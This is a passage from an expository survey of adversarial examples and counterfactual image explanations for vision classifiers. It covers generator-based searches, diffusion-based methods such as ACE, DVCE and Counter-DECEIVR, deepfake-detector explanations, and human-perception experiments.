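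In the pictures made with a flow, the gap at the top of the 4 closed into the loop of a 9, while the slant and stroke width stayed the same. Hair turned blond, and the centre of the X-rays brightened so that the heart looked larger. The same search run directly on the pixels produced noise. The method also worked with a network that counts pedestrians in a shopping centre. When the search raised the count, people appeared at the edges of the picture or around dark areas.

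The simple classifiers assigned the flow's pictures to the new class far more often than the noise images. The ten real pictures nearest to the flow's pictures also belonged to the new class more often. These checks show that the altered pictures resemble the new class, but they are weaker evidence of how the original classifier works. A convincing picture of a blond person would pass them whether the network had responded to the hair or to something that usually accompanies it.

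Flows need a lot of memory for large pictures, so Dombrowski and colleagues also tried generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, the generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A GAN usually has no encoder, so one has to search for a code that roughly reproduces the original picture. In one portrait the GAN failed to reproduce an arm properly. It also altered highly structured backgrounds before the search for a counterfactual began, and they changed further during that search. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to the generator and the imperfect codes, not to the classifier.

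### Realistic pictures that the classifier still gets wrong

A generator prior removes most of the noise, but it doesn't ensure that the new label is correct. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) used one to build attacks in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They trained a GAN with 64-number codes on 60,000 MNIST digits, and a second network to find the code of a given digit. Their search drew 5,000 random codes close to the digit's own code and widened the range in steps of 0.01 until the classifier gave some of the resulting pictures another label. It then kept the picture with the nearest code. The search doesn't require gradients, so it also works on a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees.

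Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 was enough to make LeNet, a small neural network, classify it as a 3. Over 100 test digits, the average distance between the generator's codes for the original and altered digits was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, which had 98.7% accuracy. In a small pilot study with 20 digits, participants judged the altered digits to look handwritten in 88% of answers for the random forest and 71% for LeNet.

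A natural adversarial example only has to change the classifier's label, so the new label may be right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes sometimes make a picture look as if it belongs to another class. In their tests on photographs of churches and towers, where the classifier was only 71.3% accurate, some changes sharpened a roof or turned a tree into a tower. A person might well agree that the new picture shows a tower, which would make the flip correct, as with the smile copy.

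Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, let people settle the true label. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic picture that the classifier labels differently from people, whether or not it resembles an existing picture. Their GAN takes a class as well as a code, so one can ask it for a 7. Starting from a random code, the search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

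- minus the logarithm of the probability that the attacked classifier gives to a chosen wrong class
- a penalty for moving the code more than a little from where it started, which keeps the results varied
- minus the logarithm of the probability that another classifier, trained along with the GAN, gives to the class that the GAN is supposed to draw.

Five paid workers then labelled each picture, and the majority decided its label. Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers that had mathematical guarantees against L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. The guarantees meant that attacks within that limit could succeed on at most 35.0% of the digits for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. The classifiers mislabelled all the generated pictures by design, and people confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% of them for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. The guarantees still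 hold, because they cover only small changes to existing pictures.

The next table shows the results for classifiers with adversarial training. The two attacks are not directly comparable, because projected gradient descent (PGD) had to stay within a perturbation budget and could aim for any wrong label.

| Pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Success of PGD | Success of the GAN search |
|---|---|---|---|
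| MNIST digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, female or male | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

Annotators shown a generated digit next to a real one picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but they could usually read it. Other classifiers also usually labelled the digits correctly. For example, a ResNet with ordinary training was right on 92.7% of the digits that had fooled the robust MNIST network and whose labels people had confirmed. The errors were therefore mostly specific to the attacked network, and combining a robust classifier with a generator would not have prevented them.

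In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed picture that the classifier gets wrong although its original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. To find such examples, they searched for a change *ζ* to the picture's code *z* that maximised the classifier's loss on the generated image *G(z + ζ)*, with no number in the code changing by more than 0.3. They trained a separate generator for each class, so that the generator for 8s would draw only 8s.

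The true data manifold for photographs is unknown, so *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* also uses a synthetic dataset whose manifold is known. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Each image's code consists of its letter, font and transformations. After an ordinary attack on the pixels, the nearest point on the manifold to the altered letter was almost always the original letter, which means the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. Adversarial examples on the manifold also existed, but they were much harder to find and looked like ordinary variations of a letter. On other datasets, searching on the manifold removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

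Stutz and his co-authors trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more training pictures, the networks made fewer errors on test pictures and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the kind of mistake that an ordinary test set also uncovers. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) found, on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, a similar association between accuracy and resistance to searches over codes.

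When the search uses a generator prior, the more errors a classifier makes on realistic images, the more likely the search is to stop at one of those errors instead of a correct flip. This would happen even with an ideal distance. The result would mislead a customer, because it would show a change that should not have changed the label.

Stutz and colleagues also show how much this approach depends on the generator. On small portraits from CelebA, their generators were weak and most of the on-manifold examples were not very realistic. A search over codes stays on the manifold the generator has learned, which may differ from the manifold of real images.

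### What the generator hides

The image this search produces depends on both what the classifier uses and what the generator can draw, and a viewer sees only their combined effect. In the second toy example, each faint pixel is 0.001 in class A and −0.001 in class B. A generator that has learned this perfectly is *G(z) = (z, 0.001z, …, 0.001z)*. We can compare three classifiers, one that uses only pixel 1, one that uses only the faint pixels, and one that uses both.

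All three scores are zero when *z* is zero, so the search gives the same picture for each. Pixel 1 is visibly different in this picture, even when the classifier ignores it. The generator can't change the faint pixels without changing pixel 1, because they always vary together in the data.

A less complete generator can also hide the faint pixels by always setting them to zero. If *G(z)* is *(z, 0, …, 0)*, encoding and redrawing the class A image lowers the score of the classifier that uses both kinds of pixel from 2 to 1 before the search starts. A simple check is to run the redrawn original through the classifier. If the score changes a lot, the generator has removed or added something that affects it. The generator may still tie features together, as in the last example, without changing this score much.

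The generator can also add detail that is missing from the classifier's input. Dombrowski and colleagues generated portraits of 1024 by 1024 pixels with a large GAN, but shrank them to 64 by 64 for the classifier. This removed most of the skin texture and locks of hair that a viewer sees in the full-size portraits.

Which picture is nearest also depends on the generator. Suppose each code is a pair of numbers from a normal distribution. If we rotate each pair around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, the codes have the same distribution as before. The generator still produces each picture as often as before, but different pictures are now neighbours. Training a generator to match the data doesn't favour either arrangement, and the search may return a different picture for each. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that generators that fit the same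 data equally well can also give qualitatively different answers to causal questions, such as how a picture would have looked if the person in it had been older.

Deepfake detectors, which try to tell manipulated pictures from genuine ones, often rely on fine traces that people cannot see, as Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026) point out in *Counter-DECEIVR*. They start from a manipulated face and use the detector's gradient to steer a pretrained generator until the detector classifies the image as real. A heatmap of the regions that influence the detector's decision limits where the generator makes changes. They say that without the requirement that changes be visible and plausible, the task would reduce to an adversarial attack.

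But if the detector relies on invisible traces, its output may have changed because the generator removed those traces when it redrew the mouth, not because the mouth looks different. The new face is still not a genuine photograph, so the label "real" is wrong. By Freiesleben's definition, the picture is adversarial if the budget is large enough to include it, however plausible it looks.

Ntrougkas and colleagues also neither expect nor want their pictures to work on a second detector, since different detectors rely on different evidence. Dombrowski and colleagues, by contrast, saw it as a strength that a second classifier accepted their pictures. Acceptance by other classifiers is good evidence that a flip is correct, but a picture that flips only one classifier may be more informative about what that classifier uses.

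### Explaining only the inputs that occur

Supporters of generators can reply that a classifier's behaviour on strange inputs doesn't need explaining. Zhao and colleagues argue that a deployed classifier is unlikely to encounter images with attack noise, and that its usual decisions are hard to understand from such images. Dombrowski and colleagues add that training happens only on the data manifold, so it doesn't determine the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. On this view, what a search over pixels finds mostly reflects accidents of training.

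The reply works for the idle weights of the first toy example, which don't affect decisions about real images, but not for the faint pixels of the second. The classifier uses those pixels on inputs that actually occur, and the generator still hides them. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that real classifiers also use faint patterns like these.

Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a dataset in which all circles are twice as large as squares, so a classifier might go by size and ignore shape. They say a heatmap couldn't reveal this, but counterfactuals would show larger squares and smaller circles. However, the dataset contains no large squares. A generator that had learned it perfectly would turn a small square into a large circle, and the viewer could not tell whether size or shape had changed the label. Only a generator that goes beyond its training data could draw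 a large square, and the theory assumes that a good generator hardly does this.

How much this matters depends on where the classifier will be used. As long as size and shape always go together, a classifier that uses only size gives the same labels as one that uses only shape. Their labels start to differ when one feature changes without the other. In the toy example, a new camera or file compression could remove the faint pixels and leave pixel 1 unchanged. To find these differences in advance, an engineer has to test combinations that the old data don't contain. A picture with pixel 1 from class A and the faint pixels from class B gets a score of 1 from the toy classifier that uses only pixel 1, 0 from the one that uses both, and −1 from the one that uses only the faint pixels. A search with the perfect generator would never produce that picture.

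## Turning attacks into counterfactual images with diffusion models

A search over codes has to start by finding a code for the original photograph, and the picture drawn from that code may already differ from the original. A diffusion model can start from the photograph itself. To train one, engineers add random noise to real pictures in many small steps until nothing but noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise in a picture at each step. Running the steps backwards, and removing a little of the predicted noise each time, turns pure noise into a new realistic picture. If the backward run starts from a photograph with only some noise added, it returns a picture much like that photograph. After *t* steps, the noisy version of a picture *x₀* is

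*xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · noise*

where *aₜ* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* grows.

### Attacking through a filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put a partial run of this process in front of the classifier and attack the two together. Write *F(x)* for the picture that comes out after a diffusion model has added a few steps of noise to *x* and removed them again. Their method, ACE, looks for the image *x′* that minimises

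*L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)*

where *y′* is the target label and *d* is the L1 or L2 distance. This is the penalty form of the problem that attacks and counterfactual explanations share, except that the classifier now sees the filtered image. The first stage works as follows.

1. Add noise to the current image. For small portraits this means 5 steps of a 50-step schedule.
2. Remove the noise again, one step at a time.
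3. Run the classifier on the cleaned image, calculate the loss for the target label, and trace its gradient back through all the denoising steps to the current image.
4. Change the image by one step of projected gradient descent and return to step 1, for 50 rounds.

There is no perturbation budget, so only the distance term keeps the image close to the original. The result often has unnecessary changes. For instance, the denoising may alter a person's hair when the target is a smile. A second stage therefore restricts the edit to the regions that changed most:

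1. Measure how much each pixel has changed, widen the changed areas by a 15-pixel square, and keep those above a threshold. These areas form a mask.
2. Add noise to the first-stage image and remove it again. At every step, overwrite everything outside the mask with the original photograph at the same noise level.

Outside the mask, the finished picture is identical to the original.

This method does not change the classifier's weights, so the classifier keeps its accuracy. The filter makes the classifier harder to fool with noise, much as robust training would, but only during the search. An image counts as a success only if the original classifier, without the filter, gives it the target label.

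### What the filter does to the gradient

The toy classifier with one useful pixel and 10,000 idle ones shows how this works. Suppose the pixels follow normal distributions, pixel 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and each idle pixel with one of 0.01. For a pixel with standard deviation *s* and added noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible denoiser multiplies any deviation from the average by

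*s² / (s² + σ²)*

With σ = 0.1, that factor is 0.99 for pixel 1 and 0.01 for an idle pixel. Backpropagating through the filter multiplies the gradient by the same factors, so the idle pixels' share of its squared length falls from 99% to 1%.

Too little noise leaves the attack almost unchanged. With σ = 0.001, for example, the factor for the idle pixels is 0.99. With too much noise, the filter no longer preserves the original photograph. Jeanneret and his co-authors chose the noise level by checking that the filtered photograph still looked like the original and kept its label.

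Projected gradient descent partly counteracts the filter, because it moves every pixel by the same amount however small its gradient is. This may be one reason the first-stage images contain artefacts that the second stage has to remove. Plain gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which don't move every pixel equally, also produced meaningful changes but needed twice as many rounds.

### How ACE performed

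Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on portraits and on driving scenes, where the classifier decides between "forward" and "slow down". They compared it with DiVE and STEEX, which use older kinds of generator, and with DiME, their own earlier diffusion method. The table gives the results for changing "smiling" on CelebA portraits. COUT measures how early the classifier's probabilities move to the new class as the changed pixels replace those in the original, starting with the most changed. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

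| Method | Fréchet Inception Distance | The same, on separate pictures | Facial attributes changed | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | 29.4 | – | – | – |
| STEEX | 10.2 | – | 4.11 | – |
| DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 3.72 | 0.53 |
| ACE with L1 | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| ACE with L2 | 1.90 | 4.56 | 2.77 | 0.62 |

The second column favors methods that leave most pixels alone, because it compares the altered portraits with their own originals. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore introduced the third column, which compares them with other portraits, and ACE's lead is much smaller in that column. They write that ACE beats DiME on every CelebA measure, which is nearly right, but for age the L1 version changed slightly more attributes than DiME (3.20 against 3.13). DiME also had the better COUT on larger portraits.

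On the driving scenes, ACE flipped 99.9% of the labels, compared with 90.5% for DiME. It often did so by adding traffic-light colours to buildings. Reddish walls presumably wouldn't make a driver slow down, so many of these flips are probably classifier mistakes that engineers would find useful to see.

ACE did worse on ImageNet, with a ResNet50 and three pairs of similar classes. The L1 version changed the classifier's prediction for only 47% of the pictures in the zebra and sorrel horse pair, and for 77% and 85% in the other two. Some zebras were classified as horses partly because ACE had added a stable behind them. Jeanneret and colleagues think that the classifier uses the scene as well as the animal, and that it makes little sense to choose a target class without knowing anything about the picture.

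Their ablations cover the second stage and the choice of attack. Without the mask, the portraits changed 3.48 attributes on average instead of 2.94, while the flip rate stayed at 99.8% to 99.9%. When they passed the first-stage images through the diffusion model again, using all the denoising steps instead of the attack's shortened schedule, the flip rate fell to 93.4%. So about one flip in fifteen depended on the exact filter used in the attack. Attacks on plain classifiers usually produce noise, so the filter is probably what makes ACE's changes visible, but none of the ablations removes it to measure its contribution.

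The paper also includes an unusual check with real photographs. Many of the images that changed the classifier's answer from "young" to "old" showed a frown, so the researchers photographed one person before and after frowning, and the classifier's answer changed. Other images suggested that the smile classifier responds to high cheekbones and red cheeks. It classified an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as "smiling", and red make-up increased its confidence. These tests involved only one or two people, but the photographs were made without the diffusion model or the attack.

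### Guiding the denoising itself

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduces DVCE, a method in which the classifier directly influences the denoising. The group had already made counterfactual images with robust classifiers and wanted a method that also worked for accurate non-robust classifiers on ImageNet.

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 100 of a 200-step process. This late start preserves the overall layout.
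2. Estimate the clean picture from the noisy one in a single jump, by subtracting all the predicted noise at once. An ordinary classifier has never seen noisy pictures, so it gets this estimate instead.
3. Calculate two gradients with respect to the noisy picture. One is for the logarithm of the target class's probability, and the other is for the L1 distance between the estimate and the original photograph.
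4. Scale each gradient to length 1 and combine them as *g = 0.1 · (class gradient) − 0.15 · (distance gradient)*.
5. Multiply *g* by the length of the diffusion model's own prediction for the next picture and by the variance of that step, add the result to the prediction, and take the denoising step. Repeat from step 2.

Using a classifier's gradient in this way is called classifier guidance. The scaling in steps 4 and 5 adapts to each image because a raw gradient can be thousands of times longer for one picture than for another, so a fixed multiplier that works for a picture of a dog may ruin one of a volcano. Blended Diffusion, an editing method the group adapted for comparison, needed different settings for each image, while DVCE used 0.1 and 0.15 for every image.

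Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) point out in *Back to the Feature* that the last half of the denoising mostly forms local texture, so a method that starts there can hardly change an object's position or pose. This limitation matters most for the videos they work on. For photographs, Augustin and colleagues also tried starting at a quarter and at three quarters of the process, and judged the halfway point the best compromise between closeness to the original image and visible features of the new class.

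These five steps are not enough with a plain classifier. In one example, the task was to turn a ladybug into a weevil using a Swin transformer as the classifier. Its confidence in "weevil" rose to 99% although the picture had hardly changed, so the diffusion model had in effect helped to make an adversarial example. *DocVCE* (2025) reports the same problem for scanned documents.

The factor *s² / (s² + σ²)* may explain this. ACE keeps the noise at the same level in all 50 rounds, but in DVCE it falls to zero as the picture nears completion. By then, the one-jump estimate barely differs from the current picture, so the classifier's noisy gradient passes through it with little filtering.

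### The cone projection

DVCE's remedy is to bring in a second, robust classifier, whose gradients are readable. Let *v* be the plain classifier's gradient and *w* the robust one's. The cone around *v* contains every direction within an angle α of it, and Augustin and colleagues set α to 30°. They project *w* onto this cone and use the result as the class gradient in step 4. If *w* already lies within the cone, it stays as it is. Otherwise

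*P(w) = (u · w) u*, with *u = cos α · v/‖v‖ + sin α · w⊥/‖w⊥‖*

where *w⊥ = w − (w·v / ‖v‖²) v* is the part of *w* at right angles to *v*. The vector *u* has length 1 and lies on the edge of the cone, on the side nearest to *w*.

For example, if *v = (1, 0)* and the robust gradient is *w = (1, 2)*, the angle between them is 63°. Then *w⊥ = (0, 2)* and *u = (0.87, 0.5)*. The product *u · w* is 1.87, so the projection of *w* onto *u* is (1.62, 0.93). Step 4 scales this back to length 1, which gives *u*. The table repeats the calculation for other robust gradients.

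| Robust gradient *w* | Angle to *v* | Projection | Direction after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 27° | (2, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| (1, 2) | 63° | (1.62, 0.93) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| (−1, 2) | 117° | (0.12, 0.07) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| (−2, 1) | 153° | (−1.07, −0.62) | (−0.87, −0.50) |

In the first three rows, the step raises the plain classifier's probability for the target class, at 87% or more of the fastest possible rate. Augustin and colleagues say that this always holds for angles α below 90°. The last row is an exception, because when the gradients are more than 120° apart, the formula as printed points away from the target class, whereas the exact projection onto the cone would be zero. This probably happens rarely, because two unrelated directions in a space with nearly 200,000 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular.

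Wang and colleagues and Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, describe the method as aligning the plain gradient with the robust one, which reverses the order of the two classifiers in the published formula. If the gradients are at right angles, their version would give a step 60° from the plain gradient and 30° from the robust one, while the published formula gives a step 30° from the plain gradient and 60° from the robust one.

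The evidence for the cone consists of example pictures. In one, the Swin transformer classified an altered ladybug image as a weevil with 99% confidence both with and without the cone, but the ladybug visibly became a weevil only with it. In another, the confidence that an altered ringlet butterfly was a monarch rose from 47% without the cone to 98% with it. Cone angles of 15° or less often produced no recognisable features of the new class, while angles of 30° or more produced them in every picture shown.

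Augustin and colleagues wanted to compare DVCE with their group's earlier L1.5 images, which need a robust classifier, so they explained a robust ResNet50 and left out the cone. The paper's main scores therefore don't measure the cone's effect. Twenty machine-learning researchers rated 44 cases to produce the last three rows of the table.

| | DVCE | L1.5 images | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
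| L1 distance from the original | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
| Average probability of the target class | 93.2% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle but understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

The L1.5 images had a budget of 150, three times that in the group's earlier study, which may be why raters liked them less this time. Blended Diffusion's images looked realistic partly because it sometimes left the original unchanged. Its attempt to turn a siamang into a gorilla scored 80% for realism and 20% for meaningful features.

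### Whose evidence the picture shows

The cone keeps each step's direction close to the plain classifier's gradient, but the viewer sees the final image, after the diffusion model has cleaned it. In the first toy example, the plain and robust gradients are 84° apart. The projection raises pixel 1's share of the step's squared length from 1% to 34%, and the rest is in the idle pixels. A diffusion model trained on real images then removes most of the change to the idle pixels. This leaves a visible change in pixel 1, which comes mainly from the robust classifier.

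This is harmless if the plain classifier also uses pixel 1. But if it uses only the faint pixels of the second toy, and the robust classifier uses only pixel 1, their gradients are at right angles, and a quarter of the step's squared length goes to pixel 1, which the plain classifier ignores. In real images the faint pixels always vary with pixel 1, so the diffusion model may well change both, which flips the label. The viewer would see pixel 1 change and wrongly conclude that it caused the flip.

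Augustin and colleagues chose an angle of 30° because larger angles drift further from the plain classifier they want to explain. They also combined three plain classifiers with three robust ones, and found that swapping the robust classifier changed the pictures about as much as changing the random seed. But the pictures may be this similar only because the robust classifiers contribute the same features, since all three learned from ImageNet and went through the same kind of robust training.

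Another of their results is better evidence. When the robust ResNet50 was itself the classifier being explained, pictures of Granny Smith apples contained text-like marks, which the group had earlier traced to a watermark in the training photographs. The marks did not appear in the pictures for two plain classifiers, even though the same robust network steered how those pictures were generated. So the robust classifier cannot insert just anything it associates with a class. But the comparison covered only a handful of pictures, and it doesn't show that the plain classifiers use every feature that does appear.

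Luu and colleagues object that the robust classifier may obscure what the target classifier contributes. They avoid using a robust classifier by choosing the region to edit from a heatmap, setting the gradient to zero outside it, and running more attack steps inside it. However, their generator also receives a text description of the target class. Wang and colleagues criticise another method, UVCE, for naming the target class in its prompt, because the generator then adds what it learned about that class in training. The same criticism applies to Luu and colleagues' method, and removing the robust classifier doesn't help much if the text prompt also obscures what the target classifier contributes.

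### Replacing the robust classifier

Several later methods look for a filter that doesn't require a robust classifier. DocVCE uses the classifier implicit in a diffusion model that accepts class labels. The difference between the model's predictions with and without the label shows which changes would make the label more likely. DocVCE compares this direction with the target classifier's gradient patch by patch, and sets the gradient to zero wherever the angle between them is too large. This filter can only delete parts of the target classifier's gradient, while the cone adds a part from the robust classifier. The risk is that the filter deletes something the target classifier uses but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class.

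*CLEAR* (2026) takes a similar approach to the conflict between classifier and generator. It splits the classifier's gradient into components relative to the direction the generator is moving and regulates them separately, because a conflict doesn't make the whole gradient harmful. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose where edits may go. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* builds the classifier into the diffusion model, along with human-readable concepts that users can switch on or off. Building in the classifier seems to bring back the problem of explaining a model that nobody has deployed.

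Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that filtering out unrealistic changes is not enough, because a classifier's score can also have small, unrepresentative dips among realistic images, and the search for the nearest flip will find them. They say ACE, DiME and most other methods have no protection against this. Their method first trains a copy of the classifier to give the same answers under attacks and on blended images, which smooths out the dips. It then follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model and stops when the original classifier's label flips.

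The copy also guides the image generation, as the robust classifier does in DVCE. But it was trained on the target classifier's outputs, so it should be closer to the model being explained, although smoothing will remove some real quirks along with the accidental ones. Bender and colleagues also prevent the search from making the same change twice. If the first image removes a man's bow tie, the next has to change something else, such as his hat.

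A method can also rely on the generator alone. Wang and colleagues adjust the noise that a video generator turns into a clip. They first make the generator reproduce the original video, then follow the target classifier's gradient until the label changes. A penalty on differences in visual style keeps the new clip similar to the original. One of their classifiers recognised emotions with 98.9% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 0% under attack. The method still produced clips in which a neutral face visibly became fearful or disgusted. For human actions, however, they explained an adversarially trained classifier, which was only 54.2% accurate.

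### Deepfake detectors

Deepfake detectors are hard for all these methods because much of the evidence they use is invisible, and the filters remove invisible changes. When Ntrougkas and colleagues trained ACE's diffusion model on a collection of manipulated faces, ACE changed the detectors' answer from fake to real in only 50% to 65% of cases. They also object that ACE starts from a low noise level, which limits it to nearly adversarial edits that can flip the label without showing what changed. At high noise levels, however, a one-jump estimate like DVCE's from an ordinary diffusion model is too blurry for the detector's gradient to mean much.

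The Counter-DECEIVR method uses a rectified flow model, which is related to diffusion models but moves between noise and image along nearly straight paths. A single step therefore gives a fairly sharp estimate of the final image, even from high noise.

1. Run the model towards noise, starting from the manipulated face.
2. Run it back, at first heading straight for the original picture.
3. From a chosen step onwards, let the model follow its own course. At each step, also estimate the clean face, calculate the detector's gradient, and add a push of 5% to 10% of the length of the model's own step.
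4. Throughout the third phase, use a heatmap of the regions that influenced the detector to limit the changes. Elsewhere, the model keeps reconstructing the original.

The table compares it with ACE and with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that the researchers trained further on deepfakes with each detector's gradient. Each cell gives the share of 400 faces whose label flipped, followed by COUT.

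| Face collection and detector | ACE | Stable Diffusion | Counter-DECEIVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, EfficientNet | 55%, −0.10 | 98%, 0.44 | 100%, 0.82 |
| FaceForensics++, Swin-v2 | 50%, −0.09 | 96%, 0.73 | 95%, 0.75 |
| Celeb-DF, EfficientNet | 50%, −0.11 | 95%, 0.30 | 100%, 0.61 |
| Celeb-DF, Swin-v2 | 65%, 0.19 | 98%, 0.80 | 100%, 0.99 |

Without the heatmap, COUT on the first row fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and the edits spread over the whole picture. The heatmap keeps the edits in the regions it marks, which makes them easier to read. But because the method determines where the edits go, their location is not independent evidence of which regions the detector relies on.

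Ntrougkas and colleagues test whether redrawing a face is enough to erase the traces of manipulation. When the model only reconstructs the face, without a guided step, none of the labels flip, which shows that enough traces survive encoding and decoding for the detector to keep its label. They conclude that the flips come from the guided edit and not from passing the picture through the generator.

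It doesn't cover the third phase, where the model is no longer steered toward the original and redraws part of the face with the text prompt "A real face". Separating the generator's effect from the detector's would require running that phase with the detector's push set to zero and counting the flips, and the paper doesn't report such a run. It does acknowledge that some changes come from the generator when the third phase starts early. In one series of pictures a person's glasses disappear, which the researchers attribute to what the flow model has learned about faces rather than to the detector.

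## Testing whether a changed image explains the classifier

Running a changed image through the classifier shows whether the label flips. It is much harder to check that the change a viewer sees caused the flip, because a generator or second classifier used to make the image may have added that change. Researchers have tried to test this by showing the images to people, applying the methods to classifiers with a known bias, running the images through another classifier, and retraining the original classifier on them.

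### Do people see the change, or relabel the image?

People can see what has changed in an image without changing their minds about what it shows. For example, they notice the agency's name on the marked cow but still call it a cow. Whether the classifier's new label is correct depends on how people label the image, but the image can explain something to them only if they can also describe the change.

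In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks designed for networks also affect people. They built each attack against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the outer parts of the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the common limit of 8. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog".

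Any distortion might cause mistakes at that speed, so they also showed images with the attack pattern turned upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked images than on the upside-down controls. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, someone sorting cats and dogs might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40 steps. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance.

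Elsayed and colleagues judged that a person without a time limit would generally still name the original class, so their participants had made mistakes and the true label had not changed. The true label therefore has to come from people who have time to look. Elsayed and colleagues also prefer to define an adversarial example as one designed to cause a mistake, rather than as one whose changes are imperceptible. Requiring imperceptible changes would make adversarial examples for people impossible, because changing a person's answer means changing what they perceive.

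Several of the same researchers later found weaknesses in this design. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) pointed out that with just two buttons, a participant who only finds the cat less clear will sometimes press "dog". A change of 32 steps can also hide parts of the animal. With unlimited time for the cat and dog task, 50 online participants still got 13.5% of the attacked images wrong, against 8.9% of the controls, so part of the original effect may come from hidden detail.

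They then ran three experiments with smaller changes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, no time limit and about 390 participants each. People saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one version, the researchers had attacked the two copies towards different classes and alternated the question between those classes. People's answers for the same pair changed with the question, which a general preference for the sharper or cleaner copy can't explain. Averaged over the four sizes of change, people chose the copy attacked towards the class they were asked about roughly 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

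With a change of 2 steps, people's choices matched the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images. If people and networks guess whenever the attack has no effect on them, the attack determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's. People made few errors when asked what a single image showed, even at 16 steps.

These results make the condition "a change people do not notice" hard to apply, because the answer depends on how people are asked. An attack can leave the label everyone gives an image unchanged and still affect which copy a crowd finds more cat-like. However, the few errors at 16 steps support the assumption behind Altmeyer and colleagues' size-based definition, at least for small L-infinity changes to photographs.

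The assumption fails with a larger L2 budget and a robust classifier. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ResNet50 networks to change photographs from nine animal groups. Online raters saw each result for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine groups. The L2 budget went up to 30, about two and a half times the largest L2 distance that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. Spread evenly, this is about 20 brightness steps in every value. Random changes of this size don't affect people's answers.

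Changes made using a plain network hardly affected the raters. When the changes came from a network trained against L2 attacks of size 3, about 90% of the answers no longer named the original animal. When those changes targeted a particular animal, 60% of raters named it, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no effect. Showing the images for between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. People were still less sensitive than networks, and typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did.

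Gaziv and colleagues suggest that human vision has undiscovered "bugs". But if the true label is whatever competent people say, a frog photograph that most people now call a dog has probably changed its label, and a robust classifier that also labels it "dog" is right. Settling this would require showing people the images without a time limit. Either way, the images within an L2 distance of 30 of a photograph can include both noisy versions that fool only a plain network and pictures that most people relabel, so distance alone can't be used to distinguish an attack from a correct flip.

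Human tests can also make images look more meaningful than they are, because the list of possible answers gives people a hint. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate the machine's label for many kinds of image, including television-like static and collages of features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from people using colour and other superficial features to guess from a short list of answers. When the experimenters controlled for the choice of images, the answers on offer, the attack and the training data, agreement fell almost to chance.

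Studies that ask people to rate counterfactual images have the same weakness if they ask whether an image "shows meaningful features of the target class", because the question names the class. A stricter test would show people the original and the changed copy and ask them to describe the difference in their own words.

Even an image that passes this stricter test may not explain the classifier. The generator may have changed the visible feature along with a faint one that the classifier uses but viewers can't detect. A researcher can check for this by building a classifier for which the features it uses are known in advance.

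### Does the method recover a planted cue?

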